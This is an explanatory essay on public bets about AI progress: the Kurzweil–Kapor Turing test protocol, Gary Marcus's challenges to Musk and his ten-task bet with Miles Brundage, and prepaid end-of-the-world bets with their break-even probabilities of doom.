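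Alexander answered that GPT-4o did about as well on new prompts of similar difficulty. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit in eyeshadow, and later agreed that GPT-4o's attempt was convincing. Marcus himself found that GPT-4o could draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. These successes make contamination an unlikely explanation for the five correct pictures. But people ran these checks informally after the result, when both sides already had an opinion to defend. A reader proposed a better rule, under which Gwern would have written extra prompts of similar difficulty for the final test. The IMO already has this protection because its problems are new every year.

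Disputes can also arise when only the developer can run the system. In 2022 Alexander depended on Google to run his prompts on Imagen. Marcus complained in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* that claims are easy to make, and that earlier systems that had supposedly solved compositionality had failed under careful inspection.

Traders commenting on Manifold's IMO market also worried that outsiders could not detect the kinds of cheating that Christiano's clarification ruled out. The market's author agreed that this was possible. But he wanted his rules to count a result like Google DeepMind's 2024 silver-medal score if the system kept to the time limit, and he could not think of a check that would prevent cheating without excluding such a result.

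Bettors have to choose whether to risk excluding a real achievement or accepting a false claim. If they require open-source code, outsiders can check the result, but an achievement by a company that keeps its code private won't count. If they trust the company, as Christiano did in his 2025 clarification, the achievement will count, but a false claim might too. An outside examiner can reduce the risk of accepting a false claim, as the IMO's coordinators did by marking Google's answers.

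### A protocol for 2029

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the two tried to settle in advance every question about how to decide the winner. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is which. The winner chooses a charity to receive the $20,000 stakes. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

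Turing left many details open, such as how long the conversation should last. The rules in Kurzweil (2002), *A Wager on the Turing Test*, fill them in. A committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge spends two hours exchanging messages with each foil and two hours with the computer, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews. The computer then has to pass two tests:

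- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The ranking makes the test harder to pass by luck. A computer that persuades two judges it is probably human would pass the first test, but it would fail the second if all three people still seemed more human.

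The rules helped in 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman made headlines for passing a Turing test. Kurzweil had a reason to claim victory, but he posted a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot and was unimpressed by it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed. Because Kurzweil and his opponent had already agreed on a much harder test, nobody had to argue about whether this one counted.

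Even so, the choice of judges could decide the bet. Under the rules quoted in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, the committee uses its "best judgment" to appoint them. A judge who knows the typical mistakes of chatbots is much harder to fool than one who does not.

Someone also has to hold the test. The foundation records wagers like this one through its website Long Bets, but Gwern wrote in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that the site had been effectively unusable for several years and recommended winding the project down. If a computer could pass but nobody organised the 24 hours of interviews, Kapor would win for much the same reason that Polymarket's traders lost. In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil's side about an 85% chance on a question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.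 That estimate has to account for both whether a machine could pass and whether someone will test it under these rules.

### Fixed rules or a trusted judge

Fixed rules treat both sides alike, and a bettor can read them before deciding whether to bet. They fail when events happen in a way the drafters did not expect. Polymarket traders who correctly predicted that an AI would win gold lost their bets because the drafters had assumed that a prize body would announce it. The limit of ten images per prompt was similarly arbitrary when Parti succeeded on its eleventh image, but nobody could dispute the count.

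A judge can ask what the bettors meant, so a good judge would probably have counted the IMO golds. But the result then depends on who judges and how. Alexander, grading his own bet, gave Imagen three points, while Surge's raters gave it one. The raters split evenly over the llama's bell. Chen was unavailable when Alexander wanted his help in 2024. A judge's discretion also makes a bet harder to interpret, since a surprising result might reflect an unusually strict judge.

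A third option is to settle the bet with a poll. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* described a $250,000 bet in August 2026 that a poll of forecasters will settle, with the terms kept secret so that they don't influence the answers. Polling many people makes the result depend less on one person's judgment, but the forecasters could all be wrong, and the public cannot learn much from the bet while its terms are secret.

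For most bets between two people, fixed rules with a judge in reserve seem best. The rules cover the outcomes the bettors can foresee, and the judge decides the rest using a written statement of what the bet is meant to test. Alexander and Vitor had nearly this arrangement, but in 2022 Alexander announced the result without asking Vitor or their judge, Gwern, which caused much of the trouble that followed. When Alexander used the arrangement in 2025, Gwern's ruling settled the matter between them.

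### A checklist for drafting a bet

- Write down the larger claim beside the terms, along with what each result would imply about it. Alexander and Vitor could still disagree about "understanding" because they had not done this.
- Apply the rules to something that has already happened, as the author of Manifold's IMO market did with the 2024 silver medal.
- Name a backup source in case the first one never reports, and make sure that the source announces the same event the bet describes.
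- Decide what happens if the result falls between the options, as "Architects of AI" did. The bettors could split the stakes, cancel the bet or ask the judge.
- Have the judge write part of the test on the day, so that no developer can have trained on it.
- Specify who runs the system, how many attempts it gets, and whether anyone may change it after seeing the questions.
- Choose a judge with no stake in the result and a substitute in case the judge is unavailable. Settle whether the people grading an answer may see the question first.
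- Agree that neither side will change the terms or announce a winner without the other.

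## What do Gary Marcus's bets test?

Marcus's bets mainly test whether AI can match highly accomplished people by a set date. They are a weaker test of his best-known argument, that language models don't reason reliably and won't lead to general intelligence on their own. He first challenged Elon Musk, who never answered. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a bet based on ten tasks for AI to perform by the end of 2027.

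### What Marcus believes

In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) described the AI of the time as "largely pattern recognition". They accepted that it could recognise speech and hold entertaining conversations, but complained that it was unreliable and still made bizarre mistakes. They saw a giant gap between these systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence.

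Marcus disputes the belief that more data and computing power will be enough to reach AGI, though he does not claim that machines will never reach it. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he thinks AGI will require combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and representations as ordinary computer programs do. He also says that the big AI companies have quietly started using symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, while still insisting in public that larger models will be enough.

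Some prominent researchers have moved towards Marcus's view. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote an essay arguing that relying on brute computing power always works best in the end. R&D World reported that Sutton has since thanked Marcus for being the first to make the case against language models.

### Three challenges to Elon Musk

In 2022 Musk said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against him, with five tests that he had compiled with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. AI would have to pass at least three of them:

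- watch films and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives
- read novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside the one between Kurzweil and Kapor. Musk did not reply.

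In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not. According to Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, the investor Damion Hankejh offered within moments to raise the sum to $10 million. Musk ignored this offer too. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged Musk's forecast mostly false, though she found it hard to evaluate because AI was so much better at some things than at others.

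In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that he had offered another million dollars and again heard nothing.

Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should either take their bet or admit that his pronouncements were off-the-cuff hunches. But they also called half a million dollars "chump change" for someone so rich. Musk would have risked a public loss to win an amount he wouldn't notice, so his silence is weak evidence that he didn't believe his forecast. Staying silent three times is not much stronger evidence than staying silent once, because the same reason would explain every case. Musk's forecasting record counts against him more than his silence does, since he has in effect moved the same prediction from 2025 to 2027.

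The unanswered 2022 challenge to Musk shows that Marcus was willing to name specific tests, but it may have been a bad bet for him. A forecast listed alongside Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave a 96% chance that before 2030 AI would achieve more than two of the things Marcus had proposed.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus and Brundage published their terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI can perform at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

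Brundage had worked at OpenAI for six years, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness. He expected very rapid progress but was not sure it would be good, and thought there should be "brakes". In 2025, according to Taylor, he forecast "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027.

On the money alone, the bet made sense for Brundage only if he was more than 91% sure of winning, while Marcus needed only a 9% chance that AI would fall short. According to a note in the terms, the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, and readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. That caution is sensible, because almost anyone less confident about AI than Brundage would have had reason to take Marcus's side.

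Both men also promised to donate their own sum whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. If Brundage thinks Marcus has chosen a good cause, losing control of his $20,000 will matter little to him. Their reputations are therefore a larger part of the stakes than the dollar figures suggest, and the 91% is only a rough estimate of Brundage's confidence.

Marcus and Brundage will choose a panel of judges together. The judges can consult anyone they like, take months to decide and consider how general the winning systems are. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may tailor a system somewhat to a task. The two left physical tasks, such as cooking, off the list because they did not want the result to depend on advances in hardware.

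The judges must decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost. Marcus and Brundage suggested a limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count even if no company has attempted it. This protects Brundage from losing because nobody had officially recorded an achievement, as happened to Polymarket's traders. But the judges may then need someone to run a test, and the two men did not say who would pay for it. The $1 million computing budget for one task is about 45 times their combined stakes.

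Readers of Marcus and Brundage soon found gaps in the terms. One pointed out that a single legal brief with no invented cases could be a fluke, and that the terms did not require an AI to repeat the success. Another noted that 10,000 lines of an operating system are much harder to write than 10,000 lines of a blogging site. A third had argued with others about how far a film's audience was meant to see one character as a Nazi sympathiser, a question that people who had watched it more than five times still could not answer. One of the bettors replied that in such a case he would accept "hard to say" from an AI, with considerations on each side.

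### Ten tasks at three levels

Marcus and Brundage described four of the tasks as ones people might expect of ordinary adults, two as requiring expert ability, and four as pushing the limits of the most skilled people.

| Human skill | Task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions |
| Ordinary adult | Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text |
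| Ordinary adult | Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious fabrications |
| Ordinary adult | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases |
| Expert | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert user |
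| Exceptional | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction |
| Exceptional | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays |
| Exceptional | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries |
| Exceptional | Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

For the books, screenplays and discoveries, the AI must work with little or no human involvement.

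Only six of the tasks are at the ordinary or expert level, so Brundage needs at least two of the four exceptional ones. If AI could do everything expected of an ordinary adult, a good lawyer and a good programmer, but no more, he would still lose. Even if he had been certain of those six tasks, to have a 91% chance of winning he would have needed about a 69% chance on each of the other four if their results were independent, and a higher one if they tended to succeed or fail together.

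A reader told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal, because producing the books, screenplays and discoveries would take something close to superintelligence. Few people can do even one of these three things, so AI could fail at all of them and still be about as capable as most people across a wide range of work.

### Litt's objection

The task of converting proofs originally covered "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature. Litt, who later bet against Besiroglu on AI-written research papers, raised concerns about how Marcus and Brundage had set up the task. He discussed these concerns with Davis, who had first framed it.

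A computer can check a proof only if it also has formal versions of every definition and theorem the proof relies on. Published proofs cite other papers, which cite others, so an AI asked to convert ten pages might first have to convert thousands. Marcus and Brundage therefore made the task easier by limiting it to proofs that rely on material already in formal libraries, or that can be traced back to it by reading a limited but unspecified number of extra pages.

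They also suggested a test of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, in which converting all 20 would count as a pass. If the judges insist on 20 out of 20, an AI with a 95% chance of converting each paper will pass only 36% of the time, and it will need about 97% per paper to have a 50% chance of passing. So the amendment made each proof easier to convert but required very high reliability, which Marcus thinks current AI lacks.

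### Where the tasks stand in December 2026

Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and he wrote that he would not be shocked if AI reliably solved none. Taylor judged him correct. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but not any four of the tasks.

The prediction was fairly safe. In September 2025, traders in a market listed on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave a 28% chance that some AI would solve more than four that year. Even if Marcus had been certain that none would, his probability would have been only about 1.4 times the traders' 72%, which gives him just under half a bit of credit.

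On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). But the judges have to decide what AI could do at a modest cost, and by that standard a count of zero seems too low.

**Games** are the ordinary-level task with the strongest evidence of success. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, an AI explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and has to work out the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. The higher score seems more relevant here, since Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring. Still, these environments are a narrower test than "almost any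 new video game". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra meaningful progress but did not claim it was AGI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026).

The novel task is probably within reach, given Taylor's verdict on 2025 and a Metaculus forecast of a 99% chance that AI will manage it before 2030. The film task also requires an AI to follow pictures and sound and to know when to laugh, so an AI that succeeds with novels may still fail with films.

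Writing obituaries and writing legal briefs both depend on not inventing facts, which Marcus still said machines struggled with in September 2026. In 2024, one of his readers thought AI might manage both tasks if developers added a program to catch a model's errors before anyone saw the answer. The bet's terms seem to permit such a program. The judges will have to decide how many error-free briefs are enough.

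The coding task is difficult because the AI must do it "reliably". Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reported that Astra could work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. A user who wants 10,000 lines of bug-free code needs a success rate well above 80%.

**Proofs and discoveries.** AI's most striking advances of 2026 were in mathematics. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to AGI Society, an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. If Astra can formalise a proof that hard, the amended task looks feasible, although 20 successes out of 20 in different fields would be a separate achievement.

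The Navier–Stokes proof might also count as a discovery. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and the judges could say that the proof answered an old question without shifting a paradigm. They could equally say that the task requires only Nobel calibre, which a solution to this problem surely has. They would also need to know how much people at OpenAI had helped.

The book and screenplay tasks depend most on the judges' taste. One reader suggested mixing AI texts with award-winning human ones and asking judges to tell them apart. That would at least keep judges from rating a book lower because a machine wrote it, but Marcus and Brundage have not adopted the idea.

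Brundage's most plausible route to eight therefore depends on mathematics. If the judges accept both the proofs and the discovery, he can lose the books and the screenplays, but he must win all six ordinary and expert tasks. A single invented legal case or remaining bug could then lose him the bet.

In January 2025, soon after the bet began, Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. At those odds, Brundage's expected loss was control over about $16,000 of donations. That forecast is now nearly two years old, and AI has improved quickly since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had underestimated it, superforecasters most of all. Brundage's chance has probably risen, though AI may not have improved as fast at the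 tasks that depend on literary quality or near-perfect reliability as it has on benchmarks.

### Did Marcus move the goalposts?

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and referred to the ten tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objected that Marcus had helped to develop a definition of AGI elsewhere, then shifted the debate to a list where several items look more like superintelligence than AGI.

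The terms Marcus proposed to Musk in 2022 support this objection. They required an AI to pass three tests out of five. An AI that could discuss films, answer questions about novels and formalise proofs would have met that standard, but it would score only three out of ten in the bet with Brundage.

Marcus and Brundage drew the harder tasks from two of Marcus's earlier lists, one for AGI and one for intelligence on a par with leading humans. The second standard is a fair reply to someone like Musk, who had said that AI would soon be smarter than any one human, but it is too high for a claim that AI has reached general intelligence.

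They also wrote only that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of AGI, not that failure would show its absence. A system can be general without being able to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Marcus can fairly use the list to show that AI does not yet surpass the best humans at everything, but when he uses it to answer Huang, he treats success on these tasks as necessary for AGI rather than sufficient.

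Within the bet, though, the amendment to the proof task was meant to make it easier, and Brundage agreed to the list in advance. Marcus's opponents have offered less that can be tested, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described AGI in a way nobody can bet on. When journalists asked him whether he was announcing AGI, he answered that the term was now more of a "spiritual" concept, according to Huxiu.

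### A bet about dates, not methods

Marcus could lose to Brundage and still maintain that he was right about language models, because their bet, like McCarthy's chess bet with Levy, sets no condition about method. Marcus had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of new environments, so he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra does this. If AI performs eight of the tasks in this way, he can say that the companies succeeded by adopting his approach.

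A defender of language models could answer that Astra devised its own notation, so a trained network can learn to use symbols without engineers building them in. Marcus complained that little was known about how Astra works, and without that information an outsider can't tell whether he or the defender is right. A bet on this would need a rule about what counts as a symbolic method, and someone with access to the system to apply it.

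If Marcus wins, how much his win supports his view will depend on which tasks AI failed. Falling short only on books, screenplays and discoveries would be weak evidence that AI can't reason reliably, because nearly all reliable reasoners fall short there too. Failures on the easier tasks would support him much more. AI already shows signs of uneven ability. Brockman called current models "very jagged", according to R&D World. Huxiu described a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself in 2026. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without thinking, and lost $62,000 in four months.

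## Can two people bet on the end of the world?

Two people can bet on the end of the world if the one who expects to survive pays first. In an ordinary bet, someone who predicts that AI will kill everyone can't win anything, because nobody will be alive to pay her if she is right. Her opponent risks nothing, so he can offer any odds. In a prepaid bet, the optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist repays the money with a premium if the world has not ended by an agreed date. If the pessimist is right, she has had extra money to spend before the end.

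Caplan and Yudkowsky made the best-known bet of this kind in January 2017. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. A pessimist betting on extinction gains nothing unless paid in advance, because no one could collect winnings afterwards. In Caplan's exam bet with Barnett, paying in advance only determined who held the money until the bet was settled.

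### The terms of 2017

Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which appear in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Under these terms, the world has not ended if there are "still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". This test favours Caplan, who would win even if AI had killed 99% of humanity.

The world counts as ended if no such humans remain and an AI outside human control is using most of humanity's "cosmic endowment" for things of little humane value. The cosmic endowment is the resources in space that people or their descendants could one day have used. If the situation is unclear, a third party acceptable to both men decides, mainly by asking what has happened to those resources. Yudkowsky said this is what he actually cares about.

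The bet also depends on what causes the disaster. Caplan wins if a person in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world, but not if someone builds an AI and turns it loose. He would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect if it happened.

Another clause counts the world as having survived if people still seem to be walking around and nobody knows of anything like AGI having happened. Yudkowsky therefore can't refuse to pay by arguing that everyone lives in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them.

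The remaining clauses deal with more ordinary problems. If the consumer price index disappears or becomes "totally bogus", the two men will choose another index or ask a third party. If Caplan dies, the person with the best claim to be his heir collects. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt only if he leaves them more than $200.

Yudkowsky also required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to end and was trying to exploit Caplan's talent for winning bets. He explained this in the comments on Caplan's Econlib announcement. In 2016 Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky jokingly wondered what he would most like Caplan to win a bet on, and chose the survival of the world. He warned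 that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but added that survival until 2030 had felt like the most he could reasonably ask for.

### The return and the break-even chance of doom

If Yudkowsky repays him, Caplan will double his money in 13 years, after inflation. That is a yearly return of 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5%.

Whether Yudkowsky gains depends on the chance of doom and the interest rate. Suppose he could earn 2% a year above inflation on savings. The $100 he received in 2017 would then be worth $100 × 1.02¹³, or $129, in 2030. He owes $200, but only if the world survives. If *p* is the chance of doom, his expected repayment is (1 − *p*) × $200, which is less than $129 only if *p* is above about 35%.

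So at a 2% interest rate, the bet's implied probability of doom is 35%. A pessimist who puts the chance above 35% does better by betting than by neither betting nor borrowing. An optimist who puts it below 35% also expects to gain, as long as he trusts the pessimist to repay him.

Caplan made a second bet of this kind with Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports a pause in AI development, and announced it on Bet On It on 21 April 2026. According to Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The other terms are the same as in his bet with Yudkowsky.

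The deadline is 3.70 years after the announcement, so Caplan's return is 2^(1/3.70) − 1, or about 20.6% a year. At 2% interest, $250 grows to $269 in that time. Colbourn therefore gains only if (1 − *p*) × $500 is less than $269, which requires *p*, the chance of doom, to be above about 46%.

| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom, 2017 bet | Break-even chance of doom, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
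| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 39% |

The interest rate matters much more over 13 years than over less than four. At 5.5%, Yudkowsky would break even on the 2017 bet even if he were certain the world would survive.

Caplan thought the new bet was a much better deal for him, because he would double his money in under four years instead of about 13. He added that people who fear AI should draw the opposite conclusion, since AI had advanced faster than most people expected and his defeat should look even more likely than in 2017. But betting against him now requires far more pessimism than before. Spread evenly, a 35% chance of doom over 13 years is about 3% a year, whereas 46% over 3.70 years is about 15% a year. Someone could have become much more worried since 2017 and still sensibly decline the new bet.

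Caplan also said that nobody except Yudkowsky had tried to make this bet with him. But Colbourn had said in 2024 that he had tried unsuccessfully to interest Caplan in one.

### Ten thousand euros for the end of 2027

Colbourn made a larger prepaid bet in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, a donor in the effective altruism movement. The terms are in Grilo (2024), *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must send Grilo or an organisation he chooses €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028.

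Colbourn thought AGI was up to five years away and that, if it arrived, the chance of doom was about 90%. He gave himself roughly a 50% chance of never having to repay. Grilo guessed that the risk of human extinction was one in ten million a year, or about one in 2.7 million over the whole bet. Their probabilities differed by a factor of more than a million.

Both men wanted the money for a cause. Grilo had given 78% of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think animal welfare was a better use of money. He planned to give his winnings to The Humane League, which campaigns for farm animals. Allowing for the chance that he would not be paid in full, he expected the bet to raise about $8,700 in extra donations, which he estimated would improve 71,500 years of chickens' lives.

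Colbourn thought €10,000 would do much more good at PauseAI in 2024 than about twice as much at the end of 2027. He also wanted to show that he was serious. He would have preferred a deadline five years away, but accepted a shorter one to get the first large bet of this kind agreed. He had hoped to bet against an "effective accelerationist", someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. He thought betting with Grilo sent a weaker signal, because Grilo came from a community that already took the danger seriously.

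By his own numbers, Colbourn was close to breaking even. At 2% interest, the bet favored him only if the chance of doom was above 46%, and he put it at about 50%. But he also expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double in value if the world survived. Anyone sure of such returns would expect to profit from borrowing on these terms, even if they thought doom was impossible. One commenter on Grilo's post observed that a pessimist who bets for this reason is really betting on high returns to capital.

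### A cheaper loan

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments on Caplan's announcement how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world. If Yudkowsky had instead borrowed $100 at 2% above inflation, he would have owed $129 in 2030 rather than $200. He would have had the same amount to spend, and he would have repaid neither debt if the world ended, so the loan would have been better for him whatever the chance of doom.

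The 35% threshold therefore applies only when the pessimist's alternative is to borrow nothing. If she can get a cheaper loan, she should prefer it, even if she is 99% sure of doom. And if she takes the bet, an onlooker can't tell whether she is very pessimistic, has poor credit or wants publicity.

A critic told Colbourn that he could have borrowed €10,000 for PauseAI and, even at a high interest rate, repaid about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, even though he had property and investments. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he could be forced to sell if his collateral crashed in value.

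This explains why he did not get a bank loan, but the bet was still expensive. Over the same period, a €10,000 loan would grow to about €14,200 at 10% interest and €16,700 at 15%, compared with €20,000 plus inflation under the bet. His stronger reply was that a loan would not have shown anybody what he believed. For the extra cost, he got a long public discussion and offers from several other people.

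Sumner had also anticipated this reply. He accepted that the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet made sense if its purpose was to put two prominent intellectuals' predictions on record. But the reward for taking the pessimist's side is then mainly attention, so the financial terms are a poor guide to how likely she thinks the end of the world is. Another commenter complained that betting a trivial part of one's income was a weak signal of sincerity.

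### Money that the pessimist can't spend

The arithmetic also assumes that the pessimist can spend her payment before the world ends. To be sure of having $200 in 2030, Yudkowsky would have had to set aside about $155 in 2017 at 2% interest. The bet would then have left him with $55 less to spend instead of $100 more, and the $155 would have been wasted if the world ended.

Yudkowsky later made a similar argument to Colbourn. One reader of the exchange agreed with Yudkowsky that Colbourn had no obvious financial gain if he had to lock up the repayment money. Another told Colbourn that he would do better to give €10,000 of his own to PauseAI than to lock up €20,000 to get €10,000 from someone else.

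A pessimist can avoid this problem by planning to repay from future income. When Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, made the objection about locked-up funds in general terms, a reader suggested giving the pessimist an extra year after the deadline to earn the money, so that she could spend everything before it. This works in theory, but it assumes she can still earn money in a world that AI may have changed a great deal. Colbourn answered that he already planned to keep about half his wealth for the long term, because he saw about a 50% chance of surviving. If he would have held those savings anyway, using some of them as security is a smaller sacrifice than the objection suggests.

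### The lender's risk

A pessimist who spends everything gains the most from a prepaid bet but is also the least likely to repay the money. One of Caplan's readers suggested that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower might depend on how strongly he believed his own forecast. Another thought the most important question was whether both men or their estates would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it.

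Grilo included this risk in his calculation. He kept his savings in shares, which he expected to grow by 5% a year above inflation, or about 20% by the deadline. Full repayment would double his money, so to match the shares he needed to receive at least 60% of the repayment on average (1.20/2). He could therefore tolerate a 40% chance of getting nothing back. Based on what he knew about Colbourn's finances and motives, he expected to realise 90% of the potential benefits. He put the chance of extinction at less than one in a million, so for him the bet depended mostly on whether Colbourn would repay.

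Security for the debt would help, but it proved hard to arrange. Colbourn had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a contract using his house as security would probably not be enforceable. A third party could hold the money, but then Colbourn could not use it. An automatic contract on a blockchain would need collateral worth much more than the debt, in case cryptocurrency prices fell. Colbourn preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he valued more than the sums at stake. That may be enough for €20,000, but it is less reassuring for the $250,000 he had offered to bet. Someone nearly certain of doom also has less reason to care what people will think of them after the deadline.

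### Should believers borrow heavily?

Caplan wrote that he had never met anyone with a strong fear of AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He argued that people with this fear obviously would if they took it seriously. If an ordinary loan is the best way to profit from expecting doom, as the loan objection holds, then a pessimist who declines Caplan's offer should be borrowing from a bank instead.

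Suppose Ana has $100,000 a year to spend for the next 50 years and thinks there is a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. Suppose each doubling of her spending would please her equally. If she could borrow without interest, she would do best to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and, if she survived, $91,000 a year afterwards. She would borrow about $409,000, so Caplan is right that a believer in her position should spend more now.

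But by her own measure, the whole plan would be worth only as much as spending 3% more each year. Extra luxuries add less and less to her enjoyment, and she would have to live with the debt for 45 years if the world survived. If she had to repay two dollars for every dollar borrowed, as Colbourn must, even the first dollar would bring her no net benefit. A small fee or a wish not to leave her family in debt could then stop her from borrowing, even if she sincerely believed the 50% figure.

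Most people who worry about AI are also less pessimistic than Ana. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100. That would be too low to make either of Caplan's bets worth taking, even if all the danger came before 2030. One critic of this kind of challenge asked whether people who feared nuclear war were hypocrites for not making extreme financial decisions. Caplan's argument is stronger against someone who expects doom within a few years, can borrow cheaply and still saves for a distant retirement, though even that person may prefer to spend money on preventing the disaster.

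### What Caplan is betting on

Caplan wrote that he saw the 2017 bet primarily as a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year. At that rate, he could have turned his $100 into $200 without Yudkowsky. He thought such high rates highly unlikely, but still vastly more likely than doom. If Caplan is right, his acceptance of the bet shows little more than that he put the probability of doom comfortably below about 35%. His writing about doom shows his contempt for the idea much more clearly than the bet does.

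Despite his remark, the bet is still related to AI, because if many savers came to fear extinction, they would save less and interest rates would rise. Starting from 2%, a widely believed extinction risk of a little over 3% a year would push the rate to about 5.5%. Over 13 years, that yearly risk adds up to about 35%, which is also the bet's break-even chance of doom. So Caplan's bet on interest rates would be close to a bet on doom if savers shared Yudkowsky's fears, but few of them may think about extinction at all.

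### What survival would show

Caplan wins the bet if people are still alive on 1 January 2030, but AI could still kill everyone in 2035. One of Caplan's readers wrote in 2017 that doom was plausible but unlikely before 2030, so he expected Caplan to win. Sumner joked that he expected the world to end in the early 2040s.

How much a pessimist should change her mind depends on how much of the danger she expected before the deadline. If she gave doom a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2100, survival until 2030 should lower the second figure only to 44% (0.40/0.90). Survival counts more heavily against someone who gave doom a 50% chance before the deadline. If Colbourn has to pay Grilo in January 2028, an observer should give Grilo about one bit of credit, because he gave survival almost twice the probability Colbourn did, even though their probabilities of doom differed by a factor of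 a million.

Every settled bet of this kind will be a win for the optimist, because nobody will be around to record a loss. A long list of such wins therefore can't be read like Caplan's ordinary betting record, where a loss would have appeared.

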